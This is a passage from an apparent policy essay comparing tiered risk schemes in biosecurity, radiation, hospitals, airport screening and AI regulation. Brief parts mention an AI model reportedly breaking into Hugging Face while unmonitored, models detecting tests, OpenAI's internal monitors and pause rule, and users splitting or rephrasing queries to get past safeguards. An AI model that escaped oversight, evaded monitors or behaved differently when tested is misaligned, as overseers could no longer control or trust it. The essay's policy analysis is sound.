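*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar numbered tiers for data, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). AI models for biology learn from large collections of genetic sequences, protein structures and experimental results, and the proposal would restrict the small part that could help a model design more dangerous pathogens. A dataset's BDL is unrelated to the biosafety level of the laboratory that produced it.

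The level depends on how much the data would be expected to add to dangerous abilities. Access becomes stricter at each step:

| Level | Access |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Managed access, with logs and monitoring for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Accreditation of each user's identity |
| BDL-3 | Approval for each use, within a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Advance screening, with further monitoring in a secure environment |

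The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0. At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer system instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way on systems such as OpenSAFELY, which lets approved researchers analyse patient records in England without taking copies.

Some evidence suggests that such restrictions could work. When developers left certain viral data out of two biology models, the models did worse on virus-related tasks. Further training on that kind of data improved one of them, so a developer who leaves data out may achieve little if others can find it and train the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data before AI developers get it. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since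 the Asilomar meeting, where scientists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering.

The proposal applies only to newly created data because existing data is widely available. Its benefit will therefore depend on how much better future data is than what people can already download.

WHO wants fewer checklists and more local judgement in laboratories, while Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules for biological data that leave little to local judgement. Both can be right, because the danger of an experiment depends on the staff, the equipment and the procedure, which the laboratory knows best. A dataset can do the same harm wherever it came from, and one careless institution could release it to the world.

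An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would set the proposed rules. A scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, a trained committee would review the decision, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Bloomfield and colleagues don't want NIH to run the system permanently, because it funds many of the researchers it would have to police. They also want the rules to bind privately funded scientists, guarantee deadlines for decisions and allow appeals. Scientists have complained that NIH committees can take months to decide on access to human genetic data, and that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

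The draft doesn't yet meet its own standard of clarity. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace it with objective rules about types and quantities of data. Those rules would be easier to apply, but laboratories could game them, for example by dividing one large dataset into several small ones to stay under a quantity threshold.

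Outbreaks are another difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists can share the data quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) broadly supports the proposal but argues that this exception would probably not work in time. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using related data before WHO declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

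An automatic exception could avoid that delay. The restrictions might lapse for a few months whenever a health authority reported a new cluster of cases, unless the board objected. This would sometimes release dangerous data about an outbreak that soon died out, and nobody could take the data back. Bloomfield and colleagues would have to decide whether that is worse than the delay, and the answer may differ between the levels.

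### Solove's objection to sorting data

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the proposed controls to the protection of sensitive health records. Privacy law already sorts data by sensitivity, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks is a mistake.

Many privacy laws give extra protection to "sensitive" data, such as information about health or religion. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that protection should be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or sharing data, rather than based on the nature of the data. Ordinary facts can reveal sensitive ones, as when somebody's location history shows weekly visits to a cancer clinic or a mosque. In TeachPrivacy's *Personal and Sensitive Data*, Solove notes that some data now counts as sensitive because it allows such inferences. He concludes that, with modern analytics, all personal data is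 likely to be sensitive. The upper tier then includes nearly everything and no longer distinguishes some data from the rest.

The same problem could undermine biosecurity data levels. If a model trained only on unrestricted data could infer what it would have learned from the restricted data, the restrictions would burden scientists without preventing much. Regulators could restrict the rest of the data too, but that would close off much of biology.

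The framework that Bloomfield and colleagues propose relies on a model's abilities closely matching the information in its training data. They think genetic sequences alone are a poor guide to how a pathogen behaves, because cells and organisms are so complicated. But they acknowledge that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone, and they say the framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from limited kinds of data.

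For now, Solove's objection is weaker here than in privacy law. A location history can reveal a person's religion with little analysis, whereas predicting how a virus will behave is a hard scientific problem. The data levels are also based on the harm that data could enable, which is close to what Solove wants. The problem is that the board translates this principle into lists of data types, which describe the data rather than what somebody can do with it.

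Regulating use, as Solove prefers, would also be risky as the only protection against biological weapons. A privacy regulator can punish a company that misuses personal data and make it stop. Punishing someone after they have started a pandemic would do little for the victims, and the authorities might never identify them. Restricting the data can make the attempt harder, even if a determined expert could eventually succeed without it.

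Experiments could show how long this advantage lasts. Bloomfield and colleagues propose training models with and without particular datasets and comparing their abilities. If the difference is large, the restriction is useful. If the difference shrinks each year because models are improving, regulators should stop restricting data that no longer matters and put more effort into controlling the models themselves. The tests would need tight security, since a successful one could produce a dangerous model.

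### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several lessons from biosafety carry over to AI. A model's danger depends on what people do with it, much as a pathogen's danger depends on the procedure. A model that answers questions in a chat window may need fewer controls than the same model with access to a company's servers. Developers could also repeat the mistake of substituting a number for an assessment, or spend heavily on secure buildings while doing little about staff who ignore the rules.

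Comparing AI safeguards would also require data on use and consistent incident reporting, preferably from the start. Models with stronger safeguards could have more reported incidents because more people use them or because their developers look harder for problems.

A laboratory tries to keep a pathogen inside, and usually nobody outside needs access to it. An AI company protects its model's weights from theft but sells the use of the model to as many customers as it can. It therefore has to filter questions and answers, a safeguard with no close equivalent in a laboratory. Models can also gain abilities from new tools or further training, so a model's classification may go out of date faster than a pathogen's risk group. Unlike a pathogen, a model may be able to detect when it is being tested.

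The most important difference between pathogens and AI models is when people learn how dangerous they are. Most pathogens are familiar before the work begins, so a scientist who plans to grow tuberculosis bacteria can look up their risk group, how they spread and which drugs kill them. An AI developer can forecast a new model's abilities but has to train and test it to find out what they are, and some may emerge only after release.

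The closest match in biology is an unidentified specimen, which WHO advises laboratories to treat as potentially infectious. Anthropic took a similar precaution when it adopted ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether its models needed them. Unidentified specimens are the exception in most laboratories, but every new frontier AI model is in effect unidentified, so a precaution that biologists need only occasionally would become a permanent burden for AI developers.

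## What happens in the lowest tiers

Ordinary group 2 pathogens account for most recorded laboratory infections, and low tiers in AI policy can hide a lot of harm too. They go wrong in four main ways. Nobody looks closely at the items in them, so mistakes go unnoticed. Small harms add up across many users. Abilities once limited to top-tier models become cheap and spread. People can also combine several low-tier items into something more dangerous than any one of them.

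### Errors that nobody is looking for

A dangerous model wrongly placed in a low tier is less likely to be noticed than a harmless model wrongly placed in a high one. Its developer has no reason to complain, and low tiers require few tests that would reveal the mistake. When a harmless model is placed in a high tier, the developer will complain about the burden, and the tests required there may prove the developer right.

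A lack of monitoring can make a low tier look safer than it is. Suppose upper-tier and lower-tier models each cause 100 incidents a year. Monitoring catches 90% of the incidents in the upper tier, while outsiders happen to notice 10% of those in the lower tier. The records then contain 90 upper-tier incidents and 10 lower-tier ones, and a regulator who relied on them might move more models into the lower tier.

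Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Monitoring might have revealed that the model was classified too low.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, and did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. This was reasonable because monitoring takes a lot of computing power, but it worked only as long as OpenAI knew which work was riskiest. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI would now have to underestimate a model's capabilities by a much wider margin to leave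 it unmonitored.

A low tier can also keep the public from learning about a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. GPT-4.1 may well have been safe, but without a report, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

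### Why OpenAI dropped its lower levels

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated each danger Low, Medium, High or Critical. It allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium or lower, so the line between Low and Medium had no effect on a release. The second version, from April 2025, has only the top two levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". Tying each level to specific commitments is sensible, because time spent deciding between two levels that lead to the same action is largely wasted.

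According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, the same update removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks, although its recent models had already reached the Medium level in that category. OpenAI stopped testing new models for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing an election. It now relies on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release.

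Persuasion fits the framework's criteria badly. One criterion requires a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, but propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is also hard to test before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that talking to a chatbot could get people to question conspiracy theories.

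The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, which is what a preparedness framework is for. A company that waits until a danger is serious may have no tests or safeguards ready. He also doubted that persuasion would always be easy to remedy, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that nothing was wrong. He accepted that the Low and Medium levels could be called useless, but was sorry to lose them because they helped people compare models and see how close each was to being dangerous.

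His objection is stronger for persuasion than for the labels. OpenAI can drop the "Medium" label and still publish the underlying test scores, but it has no scores to publish if it doesn't run the tests. A Medium rating could also have triggered a small step, such as another test six months later, which would have satisfied the principle that levels should map to actions. Google's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so at least one competitor thinks the danger can be measured well enough to track.

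Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and "is not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". Protection against smaller harms therefore depends on other company policies, which may not require the same tests and reports.

### Small harms and many users

If a chatbot had 400 million users and seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each year, it would harm 4,000 people a year, even though the risk to each user would be very small. That total is in the range of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured. But the harm would be spread over thousands of separate events, and each might look like a private misfortune. None of it would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

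A scheme that sorts by the risk of each use will therefore put the chatbot in a low tier, correctly by that measure. One remedy is to count users as well. For example, the European Commission may consider how many registered users a general-purpose model has when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk.

The best reason to keep slow harms out of the top tier is that people have time to notice them and respond. This holds only if somebody responds reasonably quickly. Nudification apps and companion chatbots, which both began with light duties, give some idea of how long a response can take.

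### Nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic fake nude. An early one, DeepNude, attracted so much criticism in June 2019 that its creator withdrew it within days, but others soon replaced it. In September 2023, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that fake nudes of them were circulating among local teenagers.

The EU adopted the AI Act the following year without a ban on these apps. The Act addressed their output mainly through transparency duties to mark AI-generated images and disclose deepfakes. A label does little for the victim, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake. The disclosure duty also doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager who makes images of classmates. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states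 to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027.

Legislators added a ban to the Digital Omnibus after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A grace period for generative systems already on the market in August ended the same day, and their providers now have to mark output in a machine-readable format, so this light duty and the outright ban began applying to existing nudification apps at the same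 time.

The correction came just over three years after the Almendralejo case and almost seven and a half years after DeepNude. It went much faster once the problem involved a large, well-known company, with less than a year between the Grok scandal and the ban.

A ban also has to be enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began. The figure comes from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. One day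 is too short to judge enforcement, but the traffic shows how popular a low-tier use can become before the rules change.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or romantic partner. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative designs. For other companion chatbots, its main requirement is to make clear that the user is talking to a machine. Most people who use a companion app already know this, so the disclosure protects them very little.

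In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It could act before any law on companion chatbots existed because data-protection law applies to every company that handles personal data. A general law thus protected people whom an AI-specific scheme would have left in a low tier.

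American states passed rules for companion chatbots after reports of deaths. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit against the company, filed that October, received wide attention. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California's law adds protections for children, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. Neither law has a compute threshold, so even a small company with an old model has to comply.

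| Use and place | Reported harm | Specific rule in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification apps, EU | September 2023 | December 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| Companion chatbots, New York | October 2024 | November 2025 | About 1 year |
| Companion chatbots, California | October 2024 | January 2026 | About 14 months |

These periods start when each harm became widely known. Counting from the boy's death would add about eight months to the figures for chatbots, and earlier harms may never have reached the news. Two uses are also too few to establish a typical delay, particularly as both caused scandals that voters and politicians could easily understand. A less visible harm, such as slightly worse medical advice, could take much longer to correct.

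One to three years is fairly quick for legislation but slow for the victims, because nobody can recall an image that has spread online or undo a death. OpenAI's framework includes a test of whether a harm is impossible to remedy. The result depends on whose harm is considered, since a society may recover well from a practice that permanently harms some of its members.

### When top-tier abilities become cheap

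The technology can also change a lot during such a delay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching given scores at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

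These figures are for running a model, while the sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency described earlier is for training one. Training costs limit who can build a model with a given ability, and running costs limit who can use it and how often.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year. Suppose that a harmful project needs $1 million worth of AI use today:

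| Years from now | Cost if prices fall 13-fold a year | Cost if prices fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | $5,900 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $460 | $8,000 |

In either case, a project that only a company or government could afford becomes affordable for many individuals in about three years, roughly as long as the EU took to ban nudification apps.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so much of the decline comes before a legislature is likely to react. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what AI costs in practice. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on their article, suggested that prices are low partly because investors subsidize AI companies that sell at a loss. If so, prices could rise somewhat when the subsidies end.

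Falling costs affect compute and capability thresholds differently. As training becomes more efficient, compute thresholds already miss more capable models each year. A capability threshold stays where it is, but many more models cross it, some from developers that have never written a safety policy. Even if those models are classified correctly, the people responsible for enforcement may no longer be able to keep up.

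The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't depend on price. The same duties apply to a tool that ranks job applicants whether it costs a thousand euros or one. But a cheap tool can assess far more people. Lower prices can also increase low-tier uses, which can then do more total harm even if each use is as safe as before.

Top-tier safeguards also tend not to carry over when an ability spreads to other models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A company can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but it can't do that to someone who runs an open model at home. If the same lag applied to hacking, a model comparable to Astra could run on home computers by about autumn 2027. It may well take longer, because general benchmarks can overstate how well small models handle long, difficult tasks.

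But defenders get the same year to prepare. They can use Astra and similar models to find and fix flaws, so an ability that was critical in 2026 might do much less damage in 2028. Moving it to a lower tier would then make sense. The danger is that a company or regulator moves the ability down because everyone has it, without checking whether anyone is better protected.

### Low-tier items that add up

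Most tiered schemes classify items one at a time, so they can miss the risk from several items combined. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, sorts radioactive sources into categories, with lower numbers for more dangerous quantities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that someone could accumulate several category 3 quantities that together amounted to category 2 while going through only the category 3 checks.

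The obvious remedy is to classify sources by their combined quantity. Three sources that each contain 40% of the quantity for the next category add up to 120%, so together they should have the stricter protection. According to the NRC, GAO recommended in 2019 that facilities have extra security wherever their combined sources reach a higher category. GAO also wanted the commission to track category 3 sources centrally, since nobody can add up sources without knowing who has them.

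By 2024, the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations that GAO had made since 2012, including one for central tracking. The two agencies disagree partly about what counts as harm. GAO wants the rules to consider economic damage and deaths during an evacuation, which would make smaller quantities of radioactive material look more dangerous. A gap in a low tier can therefore stay open for years after an auditor reports it, especially if the regulator's definition of risk makes it seem unimportant.

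AI abilities are harder to add up than quantities of radioactive material. A hundred copies of a weak model may be no better than one at a problem that none of them understands, while two models with different strengths might solve it together. Someone could also ask a capable, well-protected model only the questions that look harmless and use a weaker model without safeguards for the rest. Each model would be in the right tier, but testing them separately would not measure what they can do together.

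The European Commission's draft rule against splitting a recruitment tool into modules works when one provider sells all the modules, because the provider knows how they fit together. The rule is much harder to apply when a customer connects products from three companies, none of which knows the others are involved.

### The cost of watching everything

Most low-tier items are harmless, and watching all of them leaves people less time for the most severe risks. OpenAI gives this reason for setting a high bar in its framework, saying it wants those risks to get attention in proportion to their size. It adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

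The arithmetic supports this view when experts have to check every alarm. Suppose the lower tier has a million items, ten of them dangerous, and the upper tier has a thousand items, fifty of them dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In the upper tier it raises about 55 alarms, of which 45 are real. In the lower tier it raises about 10,000, of which nine are real. An expert will therefore find roughly 900 times as many dangerous items per alarm checked in the upper tier as in the lower tier.

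This is a strong argument against giving every item the same expert attention, but a weaker one for giving the lower tier none, because the calculation assumes we know how many dangerous items that tier contains. If it contained 10,000 instead of ten, almost half the alarms would be real.

Inspectors could check that assumption with little work by taking a random sample. If they examined 300 low-tier items thoroughly and found none in the wrong tier, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. In a tier of a million items, that would only just rule out 10,000 dangerous ones, and inspectors still could not tell whether there were ten or a few thousand. The sample would miss rare errors, so inspectors would also need a way for users and victims to report harm from systems in any tier.

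## Protections that apply to everyone

An inspector who samples a low tier may find dangerous items, but only after they have been there for a while. American hospitals had this problem with infected blood in the 1980s and solved it by taking the same precautions with every patient.

### How hospitals stopped sorting blood

Until then, hospitals took special precautions with a patient's blood only when staff knew or suspected that the patient had a bloodborne infection. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, made this dangerous because people can carry it for years without looking ill. In *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987), CDC, the US public health agency, said that neither medical history nor an examination can reliably identify every infection. It therefore told staff to treat all patients' blood as infectious, an approach it called universal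 precautions.

The precautions depend on the task. Staff should wear gloves to touch or draw blood, add a mask and eye protection if a procedure is likely to produce droplets, and wear a gown if they expect splashes. They should never recap a used needle. Staff still have to sort tasks by the precautions they need, but this is easier than spotting which patients' blood carries a virus.

CDC had some evidence that the old scheme was missing people. It had information on 33 health care workers with AIDS and no identified risk factor, 15 of whom reported contact with patients' blood or body fluids in the previous ten years. None of those contacts involved a patient known to have HIV. The workers may have caught the virus elsewhere, but if they caught it from those patients, precautions reserved for known carriers would not have protected them.

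A single exposure rarely led to infection. In CDC's monitoring, three of 351 workers (0.9%) became infected after a needle or similar object carried an infected patient's blood through their skin. None of the 74 workers who had other kinds of contact became infected. But CDC knew of eight other workers who had apparently caught HIV from patients, and five of them had not had a needle injury. Gloves might well have protected some of those five. These figures measure the risk of each exposure, but finding out how many exposures universal precautions prevented would require comparing the same wards before and after the change.

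Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 10,000 patients carry HIV and staff recognise 60 of them. Precautions for known carriers would miss the other 40. Universal precautions would cover all 100, but would require gloves and some extra care with the 9,900 patients who don't have the virus. Gloves are cheap and HIV was usually fatal at the time, so by the break-even formula even a fairly low miss rate would justify the uniform rule. The change also saved some work, because hospitals no longer needed a separate isolation category for infected blood or warning labels on blood samples.

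CDC kept other isolation precautions for conditions such as tuberculosis and infectious diarrhoea. According to CDC's *History of Guidelines for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals*, the agency's 1996 guideline merged universal precautions with a similar scheme called Body Substance Isolation. The result, Standard Precautions, applies to all patients at all times. Three categories of extra precautions cover infections that spread through the air, in droplets or by contact. *Guideline for isolation precautions in hospitals. Part I. Evolution of isolation practices* (1996) lists suspicious symptoms that call for these extra precautions until doctors know the cause. CDC's *Review of Scientific Data Regarding Transmission of Infectious Agents in Healthcare Settings* (2007) reaffirmed this arrangement.

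Hospitals had good reasons to keep sorting these patients. Containing an airborne infection can require a room with special ventilation, which no hospital could give to everyone. Staff are also more likely to spot tuberculosis in someone with a persistent cough than HIV in someone who feels well.

### How attackers can learn a profile

People can find out how a security system sorts them. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) studied CAPS, the software that American airports used to choose passengers for a thorough search. CAPS gave each passenger a risk score based on ticket purchases and flagged those with the highest scores, along with a few people at random.

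The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell when guards unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group could therefore send unarmed members on ordinary flights and see who attracted no extra attention. Those members would probably attract none on the day of an attack either.

In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search stops an armed attacker 75% of the time, and the ordinary check stops one 25% of the time. If the airport picks all 8% at random, it stops (0.08 × 75%) + (0.92 × 25%) = 29% of attackers. If it instead picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, and attackers have learned to avoid the profile, it stops (0.02 × 75%) + (0.98 × 25%) = 26%. (Chakrabarti and Strauss call this a difference of four percentage points, but by their figures the difference is three.) Profiling stops more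 attackers than random selection only if the profile flags more than 6% of armed attackers.

A group can never be sure that one of its members has a low score. In computer simulations, the profile did worse than random selection when the group waited for four trips without being flagged before attacking. When it waited for six trips, the profile was useless, and making it more accurate changed little. These results assume that the profile stays the same for long periods, that the group is patient and has a wide variety of members, and that nobody arrests a member who travels unarmed.

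In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied that a trial run can also deter an attacker. They imagined a man who will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him. His chance of success is 15% if he is flagged and 80% if he is not. An attack without a trial run succeeds with probability (0.6 × 15%) + (0.4 × 80%) = 41%. With a trial run, he gives up if the profile flags him, so the probability falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%. Martonosi and Barnett also doubted that terrorist groups have an endless supply of members with unrelated scores.

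The two pairs of researchers disagree about profiles, but both found large gains from improving the ordinary check that everyone goes through. In the first example, raising its success rate from 25% to 40% would raise the share of attackers stopped under random selection from 29% to about 43%. Martonosi and Barnett use a simple approximation:

chance of stopping an attacker = p + C·e

Here p is the success rate of the ordinary check, C is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, and e is how much a thorough search adds to the ordinary check's success rate. The paper's rough guesses of p = 20%, C = 50% and e = 30% give an overall success rate of 35%. Raising p by five percentage points adds five points to that rate, while the same increase adds 2.5 points for e and only 1.5 for C. Each point on p may cost more, though, because the airport has to pay for it at every checkpoint and for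 every passenger.

### When profiling is no better than chance

Profiling may be less useful than it looks, even when nobody can game the profile. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) proved that checking people in proportion to their risk can take as many checks, on average, as choosing them at random.

He assumed that the authorities are looking for one person, know everyone's true probability of being that person, and keep no record of who they have already cleared. Suppose person i is the target with probability p_i, and each check selects that person with probability q_i. The average number of checks needed is the sum of p_i / q_i over everyone. With N people, random selection makes every q_i equal to 1/N, so the sum is N. Proportional selection makes q_i equal to p_i, so each term is 1 and the sum is again N.

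For example, suppose 100 people regularly pass through a checkpoint and one of them is the target. Ten are high-risk, with a 5% chance each of being the target, and the other 90 share the remaining 50% equally. Selecting everyone with equal probability takes 100 checks on average to find the target. Selecting people in proportion to their risk takes an average of 20 checks if the target is in the high-risk group and 180 if not, which also averages 100. But proportional selection directs half its checks at the ten high-risk people, searching them repeatedly even though at least nine are innocent.

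*To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* derives the best strategy under these assumptions, which is a weaker kind of profiling. A small increase in q_i reduces the average number of checks at a rate of p_i / q_i². If that rate were higher for one person than another, moving some checks from the second person to the first would lower the average, so the best strategy makes the rate equal for everyone. This makes q_i proportional to the square root of p_i. Each high-risk person in the example is nine times as likely to be the target as a low-risk one, so the checkpoint should select them three times as often. It would then need 80 checks on average.

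If the authorities could keep records and search each person once, starting with the high-risk group, they would need only about 30 searches. Repeatedly searching the same people is the main reason proportional selection does so badly.

Proportional selection also depends on accurate probabilities. If the profile is worthless and all 100 people are equally likely to be the target, proportional selection takes 164 checks on average, while random selection still takes 100. With random selection, "there's nothing to be inaccurate about", as Press put it in Pacific Standard's *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work*.

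Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had chosen the wrong goal for an airport. A suicide attacker attacks once, so the airport has to stop him that day, and finding him eventually is no use. It then does best to check the people with the highest risk first. The same 100 people illustrate how much the goal matters:

| Who gets checked | Average checks to find the target, with repeats | Chance of stopping a single attack with ten checks |
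|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 100 | 10% |
| In proportion to risk | 100 | 28% |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 80 | 17% |
| Only the ten high-risk people | No limit, since it can miss the target forever | 50% |

In Meng's example, an airport can check 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker gets through 15% of the time if the airport checks the highest risks first, 34% with square-root selection and 75% with random selection. These figures depend on knowing the risks accurately, and Meng acknowledged that terrorists might game any system that doesn't treat everyone alike. Random selection needs no information about anyone, yet he found that over many rounds of checks, the chance of never catching the target shrinks about as fast as it does under the best possible strategy.

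AI companies face some risks that favour uniform protections and others that favour tiered ones. If someone seeks help with a weapon over hundreds of conversations, the company has many chances to notice, which favours checking all accounts to some extent. A model that breaks out of a test environment may do its damage at the first attempt, which favours concentrating on the most capable models. Probing an AI company's safeguards is also easier than probing airport security, because a user can rephrase a refused question in seconds without buying a plane ticket.

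### AI protections that need no tier

Some AI safety protections don't require anyone to classify the model first. A duty to report serious incidents applies after something has gone wrong, when the damage is easier to judge than beforehand. A developer with no incidents has almost nothing to do. Extending SB 53's reporting duty to developers below its compute threshold would therefore impose little burden, at least for incidents with obvious victims.

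Near misses are harder to cover. The regulator would have to define them, and a broad definition could bring in thousands of trivial reports. A developer that doesn't monitor its models may also have no near misses to report because it hasn't noticed any.

Whistleblower protection helps with classification errors. An employee may know that a company ignored a worrying test result and put a model in too low a tier. If the law protected only people who work on upper-tier models, that employee would be unprotected because of the mistake they wanted to report. Holden Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic not to declare a threshold crossed suggests that this could happen even at a well-intentioned company. Legal protection can't guarantee that a whistleblower will find another job in a small industry, and some whistleblowers will be wrong. But it places little burden on developers that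 don't want to retaliate.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, also works without sorting systems in advance. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and that standard can be much stricter for a dangerous model than for a spam filter. A single rule can therefore lead to different precautions without any thresholds. But if a company with $1 billion of assets causes $100 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 1% of their losses, so fear of lawsuits gives it far too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Small harms can also go uncompensated, because a victim who lost $200 is unlikely to hire an expert to examine a language model.

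Monitoring what models do inside a company is more expensive. OpenAI expanded its system after a model it wasn't monitoring broke into Hugging Face. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

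The last rule is good because work stops when people are unsure. But monitoring starts only at Sol's level of capability, and a duty to monitor every model would need a much cheaper version for weaker ones.

### Protecting society instead of sorting models

Duties on developers also do little about an open model that somebody runs at home, and attackers can switch from a protected target or tool to an unprotected one. Hijackings fell dramatically after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. But bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking then rose by a larger proportion, according to *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (Harcourt, 2006). Strict filters on every commercial chatbot could similarly send determined users to models without filters.

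Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for making society more resilient to AI's effects. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want defences beyond aligning models and limiting their spread. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and think it must become central. They also want institutions to change, not just resist the technology, although they accept that slowing it down can provide valuable time.

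*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes an earlier version of this argument. It points out that many existing approaches focus on finding dangerous capabilities and changing how developers build them or make them available, but it does not criticise any particular safeguard. It proposes a three-step cycle by which a society adapts to AI, and treats resilience as the ability to carry out that cycle.

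Resilience measures work without classifying models. A hospital that keeps good backups and fixes flaws in its software is harder to attack with any model, or with none, and its defences still work if someone has put a dangerous model in the wrong tier. Suppose that criminals attempt 100 attacks with upper-tier models and 100 with other models. Safeguards that stop 90% of the first group leave 110 successful attacks. Defences that stop half of all attacks leave 100, and using both leaves 55.

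Defenders still have to sort what they protect by priority, and a power grid probably comes before a bakery. This may be easier than sorting models, because officials know much more about what a power cut would do than about what next year's models will be able to do.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI transforms society. This raises a more serious difficulty, because the same slowness could limit resilience. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful tool may take just as long to replace insecure software, while an attacker can try a new model without waiting for institutional approval. Potential victims also have to pay for protection against products that other people sell, unless governments or developers contribute. The case for resilience is weakest for harms that spread faster than anyone can respond, such as a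 new pandemic, because a country has to prepare its defences before it knows which threat it will face.

### What uniform protection costs

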